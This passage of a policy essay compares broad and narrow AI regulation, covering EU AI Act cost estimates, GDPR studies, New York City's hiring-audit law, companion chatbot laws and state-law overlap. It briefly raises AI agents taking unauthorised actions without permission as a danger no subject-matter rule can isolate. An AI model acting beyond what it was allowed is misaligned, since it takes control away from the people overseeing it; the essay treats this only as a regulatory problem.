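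A February 2026 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* argued for regulating the use of AI instead of the models. Open weights strengthen that case because regulators can inspect a hospital that runs a downloaded model as easily as one that pays for a closed model, and a bank owes borrowers the same duties whichever model it uses. For discrimination, bad medical advice and most consumer harms, rules on use are probably the only ones that will still work when good models are free to download.

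Rules on use are much less effective against mass-casualty weapons, because nobody inspects a person working on a private computer. They also depend on a person choosing how the model is used, which doesn't happen when an agent acts without permission. For these dangers, governments need precautions that come before use, or that don't depend on the model at all, such as DNA screening and better-protected networks.

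### Which dangers can be separated

| Danger | Where a boundary works best | Main weakness | Separable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons from a general-purpose model | The most dangerous answers, with exceptions for checked users | Mistaken refusals, and little protection once weights are public | Mostly |
| Biological design tools | Data on dangerous viruses, and access to the riskiest tools | Public data and rebuilt tools | Partly, but not by compute |
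| Cyberattack | Who gets a new model, and when | Defenders need the same skill | Only for a time |
| Unauthorised action by a model | None in the subject matter | Any capable agent could do it | No |

Biological weapons are the strongest case for regulating dangerous capabilities separately from general ones, because few people need the most dangerous help a model could give, and screening DNA orders can provide a second check when the model's safeguards fail. This works only if the rule is limited to that help. A rule against "dangerous biology" would be too broad, since much of the same knowledge is used to develop vaccines.

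A law cannot effectively regulate cyberattacks as a category of forbidden content, but it can still treat them separately by giving defenders early access to new models. That advantage is temporary and has to be renewed with each generation of models. A law cannot treat unauthorised action separately at all, so rules limited to weapons and cyberattacks would leave it uncovered except where it involved one of those subjects.

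## What broad and narrow rules have cost and achieved

A well-scoped rule can still cost too much or go unenforced. Critics of the EU's AI Act say it will cost Europe tens of billions of euros, while supporters of narrow rules tend to assume that a law about one problem will at least reduce that problem. The evidence is uneven. There are only forecasts for the AI Act, measured effects on business for the EU's older data protection law, and mostly counts of who complied for narrow AI rules.

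### The €31 billion estimate

In April 2021 the European Commission published its draft AI Act alongside a study of compliance costs that it had commissioned from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. They estimated that the requirements would add about 17% to the cost of an AI system for a company that was not already doing any of the required work.

Later that year, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* announced a Center for Data Innovation report with much more alarming estimates. Besides the total in the title, the report predicted almost 20% less investment in AI and costs of up to €400,000 for a small or mid-sized company that deployed a high-risk system. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called the €31 billion estimate flawed and that the think tank stood by it.

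The total relied on CEPS's work, and CEPS objected to how the think tank had used it. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) suggests that the think tank multiplied the 17% by a high forecast of all AI investment in Europe from 2021 to 2025. But the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed to be 10% of all AI systems and the Commission put at 5% to 15%. Many companies do some of the required work anyway, such as testing whether their product is accurate, so they wouldn't pay the full 17%.

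Correcting only the first error reduces the estimate from €31 billion to €3.1 billion over five years if high-risk systems account for 10% of investment. The Commission's range for that share gives about €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion. Allowing for work that companies already do would lower these figures further. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission expected a supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. These costs add up to roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value.

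Mueller's figure for small companies is easier to defend. Providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. CEPS estimated that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, or about €400,000 in the first year at the upper end. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out of their assessment because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. A company that makes medical scanners probably has them, but a 50-person software firm that has never sold a regulated product is less likely to. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) was particularly worried about such firms.

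Later estimates also vary widely, partly because they cover different things. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (undated) cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that put operating costs at €300,000 a year, about two thirds of it for certification. According to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE expects companies to spend about €3.3 billion a year. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) looked only at general-purpose models and called the costs negligible. Its highest estimate was 1.34% of the investment in a model, or €1.34 million on an investment of €100 million.

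| Source | Estimated cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CEPS | 17% of a system's cost | High-risk systems whose makers start from nothing |
| Mueller | €31 billion over five years | All AI investment |
| The Future Society | 0.07% to 1.34% of investment in a model | General-purpose models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations |
| German AI Association | €300,000 a year | Operating costs, mainly certification |
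| DIGITALEUROPE | €3.3 billion a year | Compliance across companies |

All of these are forecasts, and most come from organisations with a position on the law. The Future Society wanted stricter duties and based its numbers on the European Parliament's draft, while DIGITALEUROPE represents companies that would have to pay. Nobody can measure the cost of the postponed high-risk rules until they apply, but developers of general-purpose models already have duties and could publish what they have spent on meeting them.

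### What happened after the GDPR

The nearest precedent with measured results is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data about people in the EU, whatever its industry.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. It found that, relative to the United States, the weekly number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. The paper covers only the first months, when companies and investors were least sure what the law required. The comparison can also exaggerate the loss. If an investor moves €10 million from a Berlin start-up to one in Boston, the gap grows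 by €20 million, although Europe has lost only €10 million and total investment hasn't changed.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR and finds that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Its economic model implies that consumers lost about a third of the value they would otherwise have got from apps. Much of that loss comes from apps that were never launched, some of which would have been popular, since developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Developers sell through the same store worldwide, so the study had no comparison group of apps that were clearly unaffected by the law. Other changes to the store at the time could explain part of the fall.

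Neither study puts a value on privacy. The calculation of lost consumer value counts an app people stopped using as a loss, even if it had been selling their location data. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, comes closer to measuring both the benefits and the harms. Just after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms, so fewer companies received visitors' data. But concentration among those vendors rose by 17%, as the larger ones gained market share.

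Fixed costs will probably drive some small companies out of the AI market too, or keep them from entering it. Uncertainty about what a new law means is likely to deter investors in AI too, particularly while technical standards are missing.

The size of the GDPR's effects is much less likely to carry over to AI laws. The GDPR began to apply on a single day to nearly every business with customers in Europe, including people who made free apps in their spare time. The AI Act takes effect in stages, and its expensive duties apply to listed uses. A company that sells diagnostic software to hospitals has more revenue per product than most app makers and already expects to deal with regulators. Laws on frontier developers differ even more from the GDPR, because they exempt almost every small company. The GDPR studies are weak evidence against a law that covers eight companies, but a legislator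 considering a broad duty on all businesses that use AI should take them seriously.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test such a tool for bias before using it and every year after that. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

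The main number in an audit is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

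The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and doesn't have to report that decision to anyone.

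*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search of 391 employers' websites in the first months. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and spent up to half an hour on each site. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The paper calls this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell a violation from a lawful exemption. The sample was also limited largely to employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that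 an employer sent afterwards.

The audits that employers did publish looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers had a strong reason to hide bad results, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The maximum fine for not publishing was about $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The most concrete change in behaviour the paper reports is that one employer said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in the city.

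Gerchick and colleagues later collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry survey had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The law doesn't cover all such software, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

They also found that missing data can hide a poor result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.84. If the tool also rejected 20 women who didn't state their sex, the women's true selection rate is 42 out of 120, or 0.35, and the ratio falls to 0.70.

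Averages can also hide disparities within particular jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance doesn't separate overall ratios from those for a particular position. In another invented case, a tool advances 60% of men and 30% of women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. With equal numbers of applicants in each group, the overall ratio is a perfect 1.0, yet women applying for engineering jobs have half the men's chance of advancing.

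### Test calls to the city's hotline

The city mainly waited for complaints and received very few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff had called the city's general hotline with made-up complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these test calls never reached the agency responsible. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the hotline advised one caller to complain to the employer.

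The agency had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The gap reflects poorly on the agency's checks, but it can't be used to estimate how many employers in the city break the law, because all 32 had at least published an audit.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined proposals to find out why complaints were so rare and to look for violations without waiting for a complaint. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the agency's commissioner now emphasises enforcing existing laws, so the agency's approach may change.

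The law's narrow subject doesn't explain these failures. A comprehensive statute would have the same problem if companies could exempt themselves without telling anyone. The AI Act's registration duty at least gives inspectors a list of exempted tools to check. New York City could require a one-page statement from employers at little cost. It could also place duties on the software vendors, who have the data auditors need, although a city has less power over companies based elsewhere.

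### Chatbots and minors

Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, are a more recent test of narrow regulation. Families have sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented or famous characters, agreed to settle several of these cases, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026).

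California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also prevent sexually explicit output and remind the user to take breaks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that people can sue for damages of at least $1,000. Enforcement therefore depends less on a single agency than it does under New York City's Local Law 144, which doesn't let job seekers sue. As with Local Law 144, it can be unclear what the law covers. SB 243 excludes many customer service tools, video game characters and voice assistants, but companies that offer a general-purpose chatbot may not be sure whether it counts as a companion.

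Little is known yet about compliance. Operators must report each year on crisis referrals and their safety protocols, but JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* says these reports begin only in 2027. Even then the numbers will be hard to interpret. If a company makes twice as many referrals as the year before, its users may be in more distress, its detection may have improved, or it may have more users. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, the companies under suspicion also often control the only data that could show psychological harm.

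A company could also comply fully and still miss many people in trouble. *Evaluating safeguarding* objects that California's law and a similar one in New York cover only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A teenager who becomes more isolated and hopeless over several weeks but never mentions suicide might not trigger the protocol.

Character.AI has restricted what minors can do in its app, but it's hard to credit the new laws. The company made the change voluntarily, when it was already facing lawsuits and investigations by several states. It has since gone bankrupt, and the Illinois Attorney General's Office warns in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that the restrictions are incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them.

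The bankruptcy also exposed a danger that a suicide-prevention law does not address. The company planned to auction its platform together with the private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the plan (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). They objected on grounds of privacy and consumer protection, which are matters for more general law.

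General laws also need regulators to enforce them. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that the privacy policies of Linky and Nomi lacked GDPR-required information about users' rights. Regulators have had the power to act on such omissions since 2018.

California's governor signed further bills in September, including limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. In that year's debate on one proposal, industry groups called the duties too burdensome for start-ups and a children's organisation called them too weak, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023*. Legislators had to decide before they could use the first reports under SB 243 to judge either argument.

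### How many state laws bind one company

Critics of letting narrow rules accumulate often cite the 1,200 state AI bills of 2025. Curl and Rozenshtein trace that count to MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation. About one in eight of the bills became law, and the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the laws passed nationwide as limited in number and reach. The pace hasn't slowed much, though. The April update of law firm Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) counted 13 states that had enacted or substantially changed AI laws since the previous update.

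Many of these laws require nothing of most companies. A furniture retailer with shops in New York City, Illinois and Connecticut, for example, might use AI to rank job applicants and answer questions about deliveries. More than half the states have laws on deceptive AI-made election material, and nearly all ban intimate deepfakes, but the retailer makes neither. It also doesn't train frontier models or offer a companion chatbot. Its AI-specific duties come mainly from three laws on hiring.

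Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, compare those three. New York City requires an annual audit and a notice. Illinois requires a notice and prohibits AI decisions that have a discriminatory effect. Connecticut, from October 2027, requires a written notice with details such as the tool's name, its purpose and the sources of its data, but no audit. The retailer can comply with all three at once. Its New York audit may help in Connecticut, where courts can consider evidence that an employer tested for bias. The greatest uncertainty comes from one state, Illinois, which has postponed the rules on what its notice must contain.

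By contrast, a start-up that sells a companion chatbot could be subject to chatbot laws in 11 states, the number that Eichen and Leong (2026) counted by June in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*. They find the laws more alike than different, but one difference is how often a chatbot must remind users that it is AI. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, some states require a reminder every three hours, and others require one every hour for minors. A company can meet both requirements by reminding everyone hourly, but this annoys adult users.

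To measure what differing laws cost, researchers would have to separate the cost of the differences from the cost of the duties themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that the retailer spends $90,000 a year on all three hiring laws and would spend $70,000 on the strictest, New York City's, alone. The differences cost it $20,000 a year, which a federal law as strict as New York City's would save. A weaker federal law would save more, but the extra saving would come from doing less for applicants, which is a separate political choice.

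Published estimates rarely make this separation for AI. The best-known figure comes from privacy law. In 2022 ITIF projected that 50 separate state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. The projection assumes that every state passes its own law, and it doesn't measure what companies have paid. It is plausible that conflicting AI laws are expensive for companies like the chatbot start-up, but the evidence so far is mostly counts of bills and lists of how they differ.

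### What can be compared

A low cost doesn't necessarily make a rule better. Local Law 144 probably costs New York's employers little in total, partly because few of them act on it, whereas the GDPR cost a lot partly because companies changed what they did. A fair comparison between a broad and a narrow rule would therefore look at the cost per complying company, on which researchers have some evidence, and at how much harm the rule prevents, on which they have very little. Neither study of the hiring law could determine whether discrimination had gone up or down.

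Researchers could get better evidence on ordinary harms. Connecticut's hiring rules start in October 2027, so a study could compare who gets interviews there and in neighbouring states before and after that date. The same method would work less well for chatbots. If a company adopts the strictest state's rules nationwide, teenagers in states without a law get the same protection, and the comparison will show no effect even if the rules work.

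Counting outcomes is almost useless for rare catastrophes. If the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of a decade without one is about 99.0%. A safeguard that halves the danger raises this to 99.5%. A decade without an epidemic is likely either way, so it wouldn't show whether the safeguard worked or was needed. The record of hiring audits and app stores is just as little help in estimating the size of that danger.

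Regulators can still borrow a method of testing from consumer rules. The comptroller's staff learned more about the hiring law from a few test calls than the city had from two years of waiting for complaints. Testers can likewise place simulated orders with a DNA supplier or pose as attackers to try a model's safeguards. These tests don't measure how many deaths a rule prevents, but they can show within weeks whether a required precaution works at all.
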